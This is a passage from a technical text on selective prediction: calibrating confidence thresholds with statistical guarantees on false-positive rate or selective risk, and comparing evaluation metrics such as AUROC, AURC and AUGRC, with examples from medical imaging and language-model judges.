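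On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. With the plain stated confidence, rejecting 23.6% of outputs gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7%. With the finer score, rejecting 28.1% reached 98%. The ranking barely improved, with average AUROC over four data sets rising from 0.661 to 0.670, so the benefit comes mostly from having more thresholds to choose from. The method needs no extra calls to the model, but it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

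### Mislabeled calibration examples

Human graders and automatic checkers both make mistakes. If a grader marks a correct output as wrong, it enters the calibration set as an error, usually with a high score, and pushes the threshold up. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) showed how large this effect can be in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*. Put in terms of selection, their example has wrong outputs with scores around 0 and correct ones with scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and a 5% false-positive budget. With clean labels and unlimited data, the threshold would be 1.64, and the selector would accept 64% of correct outputs. If 15% of the outputs marked wrong are actually correct, the threshold rises to 2.52. The true false-positive rate then falls to 0.6%, and the selector accepts 30% of correct outputs.

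Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating the gap between the measured rate and the true one. Let m₀ be the share of outputs marked wrong that really are wrong, and m₁ the share of outputs marked correct that are in fact wrong. Let G₀(c) and G₁(c) be the shares of these two groups that score at or below c. At threshold c, the measured false-positive rate is too high by

D(c) = (1 − m₀) / (m₀ − m₁) · (G₀(c) − G₁(c)).

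In the example, m₀ is 0.85 and m₁ is 0.15. At the threshold of 2.52, G₀ is 95% and G₁ is 74%, so D is about 4.4 points, the difference between 5% and 0.6%. For each rank k, the adjusted algorithm calculates the smallest budget that the rank would guarantee if the labels were clean. It then subtracts the estimate of D from that budget and picks the lowest rank for which the result is at most α. Estimating D requires separate data, so the outputs marked wrong have to be split three ways, between training the score, setting the threshold and estimating D.

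Users rarely know m₀ and m₁. If they assume more noise than there is, the correction is too large and the selector can exceed its budget. They should therefore deliberately underestimate the noise, because even an unbiased estimate will often be too high. When Yao and colleagues ran the algorithm with estimates centered on the true values, the error rate exceeded the limit too often. A newer method, in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), estimates the probability that each example truly belongs to class 0 and uses these probabilities as weights when setting the threshold.

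The correction assumes that mislabeled outputs are a random sample of their true class. Graders' mistakes probably aren't random, because a convincing wrong answer is easier to miss than an absurd one and may well have a high confidence score. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors and the grader marks the 10 with the highest scores as correct. With a 10% budget, the original algorithm sets a threshold that accepts 4 of the other 90. The selector also accepts the 10 missed errors, since they score higher, so it accepts 14% of the errors in the sample and goes over budget, whereas random mislabeling would make the original algorithm too cautious.

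Rechecking a few labels takes little work and guards against labeling mistakes. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) addresses a similar problem by having people label only the most suspicious calibration examples and removing those that do not belong. For a selector, the suspicious examples are the highest-scoring outputs marked wrong. With 100 outputs marked wrong and a 10% budget, the threshold is the fifth-highest score among them, so rechecking the top 20 covers most of the labels that matter. The user should also check high-scoring outputs marked correct, because a missed error there can push the false-positive rate over the budget.

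### Choosing the score and the threshold on the same data

The rank k depends only on n, α and δ, so the user can calculate it before seeing any scores. Decisions that depend on the calibration scores weaken the guarantee. For instance, a probe trained on the calibration errors has learned to give those errors low scores, so new errors will score higher and more of them will pass.

Comparing several scores on the calibration set causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a user calibrates ten scores with δ at 5% and keeps whichever accepts the most correct outputs. That score may have been chosen because its threshold was too low by chance, and the guarantee only limits the violation probability to 50%. Setting δ to 0.5% for each score restores the 5% limit. With 100 wrong outputs and a 10% budget, the selector may then accept 2 of them instead of 4, and the minimum n rises from 29 to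 51. Picking the score on separate data avoids this penalty and is usually better if there are enough labels.

Sometimes the search for thresholds has to use the calibration data. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) study two-label classifiers with two thresholds. Scores below the lower threshold get one label, scores above the upper threshold get the other, and the classifier withholds an answer in between. Rava and Gang limit the error rate among answered cases separately for each true class, rather than limiting the selector's false-positive rate. Many pairs of thresholds are possible, and the best pair depends on the data. An earlier framework, Learn then Test, handles such searches by making each test stricter as the number of candidates grows, or by testing candidates in an order fixed in advance and stopping at the first failure. Rava and Gang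 instead calculate the chance that any unsafe pair passes, for all pairs together, so adding candidates doesn't make the tests stricter. On data about reoffending and credit default, their method answered substantially more cases than two versions of Learn then Test.

### New errors must resemble old ones

The guarantee requires calibration errors and future errors to be independent draws from the same distribution. Tong, Feng and Li name this requirement as a limitation of their algorithm. The guarantee still holds if errors become more or less common, as long as their scores keep the same distribution, as in the earlier example of the two hospitals. A later section covers data that changes in other ways.

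This allows the user to calibrate on a set with an unusually large share of errors, but not to choose which errors go into it. Labeling only low-confidence outputs finds errors quickly, because most errors are there, but it leaves out the confident errors that the threshold is supposed to reject, so the threshold will be too low.

Errors may not be independent even when the data come from the right source. A model that misreads one brain scan may get five neighboring slices wrong with similar scores, so 60 wrong slices from 12 patients contain much less information than 60 independent errors. Using one randomly chosen error from each patient restores independence, but the hospital then needs 59 patients with errors for a 5% budget.

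The budget also limits the long-run rate, not the rate in every batch. If a selector's true false-positive rate is 8% and the classifier makes 50 errors a month, the selector will accept more than 10% of them in about one month in five.

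## Limiting the share of accepted outputs that are wrong

A user can also set the threshold to keep selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, at or below a limit r. The average of this share is close to what statisticians call the false discovery rate, and recent papers on language models often use that term.

The Neyman–Pearson algorithm cannot set a threshold that limits selective risk, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It relies on the wrong outputs in the calibration set being the same at every threshold, which lets the user work out in advance how many of them may pass. Selective risk depends on which outputs are accepted, and that changes with the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 might add 90 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, changing both the number of errors and the number of accepted outputs. The risk can fall if the added outputs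 have a lower error rate than those already accepted. The user therefore has to estimate the risk separately at each candidate threshold, and someone who tries many may well find one whose estimated risk is low only by chance.

### A binary search with an exact bound

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave an algorithm that allows for this luck:

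1. Sort the m calibration outputs by confidence, and let k be log₂ m, rounded up.
2. Set the threshold at the score of the middle output. Count the outputs it accepts, M, and the wrong ones among them, w.
3. Find the error rate b that solves Σ_{j=0}^{w} C(M, j) b^j (1 − b)^(M−j) = δ/k.
4. If b is below r, continue the search among lower thresholds. Otherwise continue among higher ones.
5. After k steps, return the last threshold and its bound b, which the user should check against r.

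If the error rate were b, a sample of M accepted outputs would contain w or fewer errors with probability only δ/k. Higher rates would make so few errors even less likely, so b serves as an upper limit on the true selective risk. Dividing δ by the number of steps, k, is a Bonferroni correction, which accounts for checking the data repeatedly. Each step has at most a δ/k chance of producing a bound that is too low, so the chance that any step does is at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds with high probability, as the Neyman–Pearson guarantee does.

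Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on image classifiers of the time, using the softmax score and a δ of 0.001. They calibrated on half of the validation images and tested on the other half:

| Task | Target risk | Test coverage | Test selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 59.5% | 9.38% |
| ImageNet, top label | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% |
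| ImageNet, top five labels | 2% | 59.4% | 1.89% |

The last row counts an output as correct if the true label is among the network's five most likely labels. The CIFAR-10 network was 93.5% accurate, so at the 1% target its selector accepted about 11% of the wrong outputs and 83% of the correct ones.

Test risk stayed below the target in every experiment, but the published bounds are too low for a δ of 0.001. At the 1% target, the selector accepted 3,911 calibration images and 31 of them were misclassified. With 13 search steps, the formula gives a bound of about 1.5%, but the published bound is 0.99%. A selector with a true risk of 0.99% would produce 31 or fewer errors in about one in eight calibration sets. For the ImageNet result with five labels, the formula gives about 2.3% rather than 2%. A 99.9% guarantee would have required stricter thresholds, which would have reduced coverage somewhat.

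The same paper compared the softmax score with Monte Carlo dropout. The two gave almost identical results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the softmax selector had an error rate of about 10%, compared with more than 20% for the dropout selector.

### Testing thresholds from the strictest down

Splitting δ is wasteful because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same outputs. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) avoids the split with fixed-sequence testing. It studies language models that judge which of two texts is better, and counts a verdict as correct if it matches the majority of human annotators. The user lists the candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, and calculates the upper bound for each using all of δ. Testing stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds r, and the selector uses the last one that passed.

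The user can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test. The calibration data do not affect which threshold that is, so only one wrong pass matters, and its probability is at most δ. This guarantee also holds with high probability.

Suppose a user has 500 calibration outputs, a target of 10% and a δ of 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | (Wrong + 1) / accepted |
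|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 0.90 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 36 | 9.0% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| 0.70 | 450 | 50 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 11.3% |

Fixed-sequence testing gives a threshold of 0.90, while going by observed error rates alone would give 0.80. A binary search over 500 outputs takes nine steps, and with δ divided by nine, none of these five thresholds would pass.

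If the first threshold on the list is too strict, the selector may accept nothing. A threshold needs at least 29 accepted outputs to pass a 10% target at this δ, even if none of them are wrong. If the first threshold accepts only 20, it fails and testing stops before any threshold has passed.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people, over 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set the threshold by the observed error rate, GPT-4-turbo met the target in 47.5% of splits, Mistral-7B in 54.7% and GPT-3.5 in 79.0%. Fixed-sequence testing met it in 90.8%. This run used all three models in turn, passing a pair to a stronger judge whenever the weaker one's confidence was too low. Its coverage was 55.7%, only two percentage points below the 57.7% for GPT-4-turbo with the simpler rule. These models are now old, but the simpler rule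 misses the target because of sampling noise, which would affect newer models too.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same procedure to answers from language models. It calculates the same exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound and keeps loosening the threshold as long as every bound so far is within the target. Its guarantee also holds with high probability. Wang and colleagues argue that this order of testing makes a Bonferroni correction unnecessary. This follows from the fixed-sequence argument if the user fixes the candidate thresholds in advance. COIN can also use Hoeffding's inequality, which is faster to compute but gives a looser bound. For 20 errors among 300 accepted outputs, the Hoeffding bound is 13.7%, compared with 9.5% for Clopper–Pearson.

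### Guarantees that hold on average

The linear expectation constraint, or LEC, drops the confidence bound. In *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026), each accepted output counts as 1 − r if it is wrong and −r if it is correct. The selective risk is at most r when the expected value of this count is zero or less. On the calibration set, LEC requires a slightly stricter condition,

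Σ (error − r) ≤ −1,

where the sum runs over the accepted outputs and "error" is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. This is the same as requiring (wrong + 1) / accepted ≤ r. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next output is wrong. LEC picks the loosest threshold that satisfies the condition, which in the table above is 0.80.

LEC accepts more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds, 9% more on TriviaQA, for example. But its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from a user's own calibration set may have a true risk above the target.

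Even the average share of accepted outputs that are wrong can exceed the target when the confidence score is poor. The theorem assumes only that calibration and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose a classifier is wrong 20% of the time, its confidence scores are pure noise, and the target is 10%. In about 11% of calibration sets, the ten highest-scoring outputs are all correct, which satisfies the condition, so the selector accepts some new outputs. Other calibration sets may lead it to accept nothing, but on average 20% of the outputs it does accept are wrong, twice the target. In this example, fixed-sequence testing would accept outputs in at most a share δ of calibration sets. LEC is therefore reasonable when the score can comfortably reach the target, but risky when nobody knows whether it can.

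Conformal Labeling, from *Selective Labeling with False Discovery Rate Control* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), also controls an average, but it sets the threshold for each batch of new outputs. For every new output it calculates a p-value,

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration outputs with higher confidence) / (n₀ + 1),

where n₀ is the number of wrong calibration outputs and a random draw settles ties. This p-value is an estimate of the false-positive rate that the selector would have if its threshold were at that output's score. The method sorts the p-values of the N new outputs and accepts the first j, where j is the largest number for which

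N · [(n₀ + 1) / (n + 1)] · p₍ⱼ₎ ≤ r · j.

n is the size of the calibration set, so the fraction in brackets estimates how often the classifier is wrong. The left side is the expected number of errors among the accepted outputs, and the right side is the number the target allows. In effect, the method converts a false-positive rate into a selective risk for each batch.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across batches, where a batch with no accepted outputs counts as having an error rate of zero. This is the standard definition of the false discovery rate. The guarantee holds even when the score is useless, because the method then usually accepts nothing. The batches in which it does accept something can still have an error rate well above the target.

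### How steeply coverage depends on the target

A difference of a few percentage points in the tolerated risk can determine whether a selector is useful at all. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), language models judged whether another model's answers to factual questions were correct. The judge first relied on its own knowledge. If its confidence was below one threshold, it searched the web and tried again. If its confidence was then below a second threshold, it withheld its verdict. A wrong output here is a wrong verdict, such as approving a false answer.

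The table shows results on TriviaQA with the small model Qwen3-8B as the judge and a δ of 5%, averaged over 100 random splits of 2,000 questions. The last column is a rough conversion based on the 16% error rate at full coverage.

| Target risk | Coverage | Selective risk | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 3% | about 2% |
| 10% | 63% | 8% | about 32% |
| 15% | 91% | 14% | about 80% |
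| 20% | 100% | 16% | 100% |

Since the judge is wrong only 16% of the time when it answers everything, a 20% target requires no selection, and a 15% target requires the selector to drop only a few verdicts. A 5% target requires cutting the error rate by more than two thirds, which is possible with this score only if the selector accepts just the most confident eighth of the verdicts. The selector therefore rejects nearly every error at a 5% target and none at 20%, a larger difference than a user might expect from the two numbers.

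Both better verdicts and better scores raise coverage. Web search raised the judge's accuracy on TriviaQA from 71% to 84%. At a 10% target, the full system answered 63% of questions, compared with 28% for the judge without search. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, coverage at the same target was 4%. It rose to 44% when Badshah and colleagues replaced the judge's own probabilities with a score from a model they fine-tuned to predict errors.

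These coverage figures come without a full guarantee. The upper bound is valid for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but Badshah and colleagues searched up to a million pairs and kept the one with the highest coverage. When they apply a Bonferroni correction for the search, coverage on TriviaQA falls from 63% to 1% at the 10% target and from 100% to 93% at the 20% target. They consider the correction far too cautious, because neighboring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, and point out that average error rates stayed within the target without it. But a high-probability guarantee limits how often the error rate exceeds the target, and the average does not show how many of the 100 splits exceeded it. Testing a short list of pairs in an order fixed beforehand should keep the guarantee and lose much less coverage than the Bonferroni correction.

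### Thresholds from a few dozen labels

Many users have far fewer than 1,000 labeled outputs. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested choosing a threshold with only 48. JEV is a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability for each label, but no text. It picks the better of two answers, and pairs on which its confidence is below the threshold go to the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra. The user wants the combined system to be at most two points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone. This limits the accuracy lost by using JEV, not the selective risk, but the user still has to choose a threshold from a small sample.

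Li and colleagues compared two rules, each of which picks the loosest threshold that qualifies. The point rule requires the average loss on the labeled pairs to be at most two points. The lower-bound rule requires

d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average difference in accuracy between the combined system and GPT-6, s is the standard deviation of that difference across pairs, and n is the number of labeled pairs. They drew the labeled pairs 2,000 times from two benchmarks and checked each threshold on the remaining pairs:

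| Rule | Loss above 2 points, 48 labels | Loss above 2 points, 384 labels | Median share escalated, 48 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 39.7% | 50.0% | 6% |
| Lower bound, one threshold | 6.6% | 2.9% | 32% |
| Point rule, a threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Lower bound, a threshold per benchmark | 1.2% | 0.1% | 18% |

More labels did not help the point rule with a single threshold, or the similar rule for false positives in the previous section. Here, the problem is partly the mixture of data. About four fifths of the pairs came from a benchmark on which JEV matches GPT-6, and the rest came from one on which JEV trails GPT-6 by 12 points. A threshold that suits the mixture accepts too many of JEV's errors on the harder benchmark. Using a separate threshold for each benchmark largely fixes this.

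The lower-bound rule is safer, but it can understate uncertainty when the sample is small. If the combined system and GPT-6 are right and wrong on exactly the same labeled pairs, s is zero, and the rule treats the loss as known to be zero. But finding no losses in 48 pairs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with losses on up to about 6% of all pairs. An exact binomial bound would account for this.

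In a live test on two harder sets of questions, with 100 labeled pairs for each, the rule set strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% on 570 new pairs, but it escalated 74% of them to GPT-6, so it saved only about a quarter of the fee.

### Which promise suits which user

The experiments on Conformal Labeling include a useful comparison of the two kinds of limit. Huang, Liao and colleagues ran the same network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder set of images with the same labels. They tried a fixed confidence threshold of 0.9, and also calibrated separately on each set for a 10% risk. The false-positive rates below follow from their figures:

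| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| **Fixed threshold of 0.9** | | |
| Coverage | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| False-positive rate | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Selective risk | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| **Calibrated for 10% selective risk** | | |
| Coverage | 58.7% | 37.9% |
| False-positive rate | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| Selective risk | 10.0% | 10.0% |

With the threshold fixed, the drop in accuracy raised selective risk by half, while the false-positive rate fell slightly. An 8% limit on the false-positive rate would still have held on the new images, but a 5% limit on selective risk would not. Keeping selective risk at 10% required new labels and a much stricter selector, and coverage fell by more than a third.

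A limit on selective risk suits people who act on accepted outputs without checking them, such as a doctor who receives an automatic report. However, the operator has to calibrate the system on local data and recalibrate it when accuracy falls. A limit on the false-positive rate suits a supplier with many sites, or a user who cannot predict how common errors will be.

A company that uses a new calibration set for each of hundreds of batches can accept a guarantee that holds on average, since the good and bad batches largely cancel out. If a hospital sets one threshold and keeps it for a year, all its results depend on a single calibration set, so it needs a guarantee that holds with high probability.

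A limit on accuracy lost relative to a stronger model, as in the JEV study, suits a team that already relies on that model and wants to spend less. It does not protect against both models getting worse together, because the difference in their accuracy can stay small while both make more errors.

A user who wants to limit both selective risk and the false-positive rate can calibrate separately for each, with half of δ each time, and use the higher threshold, as with two false-positive budgets. Selective risk could in principle rise with the threshold, but the user can safely move up to any stricter threshold on the list used for fixed-sequence testing, because the procedure clears those too.

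## Measuring and comparing selectors

A selector with a fixed threshold needs a test on labeled outputs that nobody used to train the classifier, train the score or set the threshold. Suppose a hospital has set its selector for a 10% false-positive budget and tests it on 200 new outputs. Its report should contain at least this much:

| Rate | Count | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
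| False-positive rate | 4 of 40 | 10% | 3% to 24% |
| True-positive rate | 94 of 160 | 59% | 51% to 66% |
| Coverage | 98 of 200 | 49% | 42% to 56% |
| Selective risk | 4 of 98 | 4.1% | 1.1% to 10.1% |

If the hospital is considering several budgets, the report needs the last four rows for each one. The counts matter because they determine the width of the interval. For example, 400 accepted errors out of 4,000 would also give a rate of 10%, but with an interval of 9% to 11%.

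These are exact binomial intervals. If the true false-positive rate were 24%, the selector would accept 4 or fewer of 40 errors in about 2.5% of samples. If it were 3%, the selector would accept 4 or more about as rarely. The test therefore can't distinguish a selector well within its budget from one with twice the allowed rate. With 40 errors, the hospital could show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10% only if the selector accepted none of them, because a selector with a true rate of 10% would accept one or none in 8% of samples.

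The report should also state whether the threshold was fixed before the test. If the tester adjusts the threshold until exactly 10% of the test errors are accepted, the results describe a selector that nobody has deployed, and the interval for its true-positive rate must also account for uncertainty in the threshold.

Rounding and ties can matter more than the choice of score. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the highest softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so those outputs could no longer be ranked against each other. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of outputs and lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. They recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision. Where ties remain, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the result over all orders of the tied outputs, so the order of the data file has no effect.

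### The ROC curve and the risk-coverage curve

Lowering the threshold step by step gives a whole series of results, which a report can plot in two ways. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for correctness has the false-positive rate α on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate β on the vertical axis. The risk-coverage curve has coverage c on the horizontal axis and selective risk r on the vertical axis. With base accuracy a, each point on the second curve corresponds to a point on the first:

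α = c · r / (1 − a)

β = c · (1 − r) / a.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots the risk-coverage curve of a CIFAR-100 network with the softmax score as the confidence measure. The network is wrong on 29% of all images and on 6% of the most confident half. Accepting only that half gives a false-positive rate of 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.29, or about 10%, and a true-positive rate of 0.5 × 0.94 / 0.71, or about 66%.

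On the ROC plot, all points with the same selective risk lie on a straight line through the origin. At 80% accuracy, the line for a 5% risk has a slope of 4.75, and the point where it crosses the ROC curve gives the highest false-positive rate that keeps the risk within 5%. If errors become more common but their scores are distributed as before, the ROC curve does not change, while the risk-coverage curve rises. The risk-coverage curve is also jagged at its left end, where few outputs are accepted, and it starts at a risk of 100% if the most confident output is wrong.

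### Four ways to summarize a curve

Researchers who compare many scores usually want one number for each. In the table, e is the classifier's error rate (1 − a), n is the number of test outputs, and r_k is the fraction of the k most confident outputs that are wrong.

| Measure | Formula | Random score | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a correct output scores above a wrong one, counting ties as half | 0.5 | 1 |
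| AURC, area under the risk-coverage curve | (1/n) Σ_k r_k | e | e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) |
| Excess AURC | AURC − [e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)] | −(1 − e) ln(1 − e) | 0 |
| AUGRC, area under the generalized risk-coverage curve | (1 − AUROC) · e(1 − e) + e²/2 | e/2 | e²/2 |

AUROC measures only how well the outputs are ranked. AURC averages selective risk over all coverages, so it also improves with the classifier's accuracy. Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking to make results comparable across problems. The difference, called excess AURC, is the selective classification gap averaged over all coverages.

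Jaeger and colleagues objected to AUROC because many methods change the classifier along with the score. Each method is then evaluated on a different set of errors, and one that makes the classifier worse may get a higher AUROC if the extra errors are easy to detect. Their example is ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class. It had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate. AURC accounts for both effects and is better for dropout, by 6.7% to 7.3% on CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended AURC as the main measure.

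Two years later, a group with some of the same members withdrew that advice. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for the weight. If a share u of all outputs score at least as high as a given error, that error has a weight of −ln u in AURC. An error at the top 1% mark has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle has a weight of 0.69. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one method above another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better AUROC. Four of the lower-ranked method's 446 errors were very confident ones on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

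Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC instead. It averages c · r, the share of all inputs that are both wrong and accepted, so an error's weight is only 1 − u, or 0.99 and 0.5 in the two cases above. AUGRC equals half the chance that two randomly drawn outputs are either both wrong or a wrong one ranked above a correct one. The paper's description omits the factor of one half, but its formula includes it. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six data sets.

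They also point out that excess AURC still depends on accuracy, as the table shows. A random score has an excess AURC of 4.9% with a 95% accurate classifier and 17.9% with an 80% accurate one, though it is equally useless with both. Jürgens and colleagues avoid this by using a relative AURC, which places each score between a perfect ranking and a random one but still gives heavy weight to confident errors.

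Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, treat that weight as a reason to keep excess AURC as their main measure. Confident errors stay accepted at almost any threshold, and they most want to expose those errors. Because excess AURC depends on the error rate, they read it alongside the detector's overall performance. In their tests, excess AURC and AUGRC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

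Herzog and colleagues have the better argument for a user with a strict limit on false positives, because such a user accepts only high-scoring outputs. But the user should check the few most confident errors before trusting a difference in AURC, since some may be labeling mistakes. AURC values from different papers may also not be comparable. Pooling five test folds can give an appreciably different AURC from averaging the five values, according to *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026).

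### Why an average over the curve can mislead at a 5% budget

Suppose two selectors score the outputs of the same classifier, which is 80% accurate. In both, the scores of wrong outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of correct outputs are also normally distributed, but they are widely spread in one selector and tightly clustered in the other.

| | Wide spread | Narrow spread |
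|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs, mean and standard deviation | 2.37 and 2 | 1.19 and 0.5 |
| AUROC | about 0.856 | about 0.856 |
| AUGRC | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| AURC | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| True-positive rate at a 5% budget | 64% | 18% |
| True-positive rate at a 10% budget | 71% | 43% |
| True-positive rate at a 20% budget | 78% | 76% |
| True-positive rate at a 30% budget | 82% | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.64. Most correct outputs of the wide selector score above that, but those of the narrow selector cluster around 1.19 and mostly fall below the threshold. The hospital could automate 52% of its reports with the wide selector and 16% with the narrow one, even though the two have the same AUROC and AUGRC. Their AUGRCs are equal because, for a given accuracy, AUGRC depends only on AUROC.

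The wide selector has the better AURC, but it is the better choice at a 5% budget and the worse one at 30%. No average over the whole curve can rank the selectors correctly for both budgets. Under a fixed budget, all errors above the threshold count equally and errors below it don't count, whereas these averages weight errors by rank.

Such reversals also occur with real data. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that a method can have a good area under the curve because it does best at 50% to 70% coverage, but do worse than other methods at 80%, where its users would run it. In *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024), one score ranked 11th on a data set by area under the ROC curve but second by expected accuracy once a threshold is set.

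A user with a fixed false-positive limit should compare selectors' true-positive rates at that limit and look at the ROC curve on either side of it. Traub and colleagues suggest averaging over only part of the curve when the user knows which part is relevant. If the limit is on reviewers' time instead, what Herzog and colleagues call error capture is more useful. It is the share of a malware detector's errors that fall among the 400 apps per month on which the detector is least certain. A selector that withheld exactly those apps would have a false-positive rate of one minus that share.

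### Comparing two selectors on one classifier

When two selectors judge the same outputs, their results are correlated, and comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this information. Suppose that, at the same false-positive rate, selector A accepts 94 of the 160 correct outputs and selector B accepts 104. The 95% confidence intervals for their acceptance rates are 51% to 66% and 57% to 72%, which overlap heavily. But if both accept the same 90 outputs, they differ on only 18, of which B accepts 14 and A accepts 4. If the selectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3% of the time.

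Paired resampling extends this idea to any measure. The tester draws a new test set from the old one, with replacement, and computes the difference between the selectors on it. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for retinal screening, uses this method and excludes the images used for calibration. *Operadic consistency* (2026) resamples language models instead of test questions. For each model, it computes the gain from adding a new signal to an existing score, then it draws 2,000 resamples of those gains. Its intervals therefore show how much the gain varies between models.

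### Selectors on different classifiers

A false-positive rate is a share of one classifier's errors, so it can't by itself show which of two systems is better. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on the same 1,000 films:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 200 | 15 of 50 |
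| Correct outputs accepted | 469 of 800 | 713 of 950 |
| Coverage | 49% | 73% |
| Selective risk | 4.1% | 2.1% |

System Y has a false-positive rate three times as high and a worse AUROC, but it accepts fewer errors and many more correct outputs. This can easily happen when a better classifier stops making the obvious errors, because the remaining errors are harder to detect.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that researchers should not compare the AUROC of error detection directly between models. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) says that doing so encourages them to make their classifiers less accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve, with errors as the positive class, is even less suitable because, as *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out,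 it can rise simply when a classifier makes more errors.

*Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) takes the opposite view. It compares hundreds of networks and prefers AUROC, along with the coverage a model can reach at a set accuracy, because these "normalize" differences in accuracy. AUROC suits the paper's question, which is how well each kind of network's confidence scores separate correct predictions from errors. A hospital choosing a whole system should keep the differences in accuracy in its comparison. Coverage at a set accuracy is useful to the hospital for a different reason, since more accurate classifiers reach the target more easily and so score higher.

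A report comparing two systems with different classifiers should test both on the same inputs and give either the number of accepted errors per 1,000 inputs at the same coverage or the coverage at the same selective risk. The report can also include the false-positive rate if it gives base accuracy next to it.

All of these measures treat every error as equally bad. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare 15,000 questions by how serious a wrong answer would be, and converted the comparisons into a penalty for each question. Their measure, UtilityAUC, credits correct answers and refusals of questions that have no definite answer, and subtracts penalties for errors and needless refusals. Three models that each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5, scored 0.82, 0.76 and 0.75. The severity of their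 errors explains only part of the difference, because Gemini also refused more of the unanswerable questions (90%, compared with 82% for MiMo). The main comparison used only whether a model answered, not how confident it was, so it tests the models' own refusals rather than a selector with a threshold. A hospital could more simply list accepted errors by severity.

### Checking accuracy class by class

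Overall accuracy on the accepted outputs can be high even when the system fails on one class. Suppose a selector accepts 1,000 chest films, 30 of which show a tumor, and the classifier labels all 1,000 "normal". Accuracy is 97%, both overall and among films labeled "normal", but the system has missed every tumor. Now suppose the classifier instead labels 50 of the films "tumor", including all 30 that show one. Overall accuracy is 98%, and accuracy is at least 97% for both healthy and diseased patients, but 20 of the 50 people told they have a tumor are healthy.

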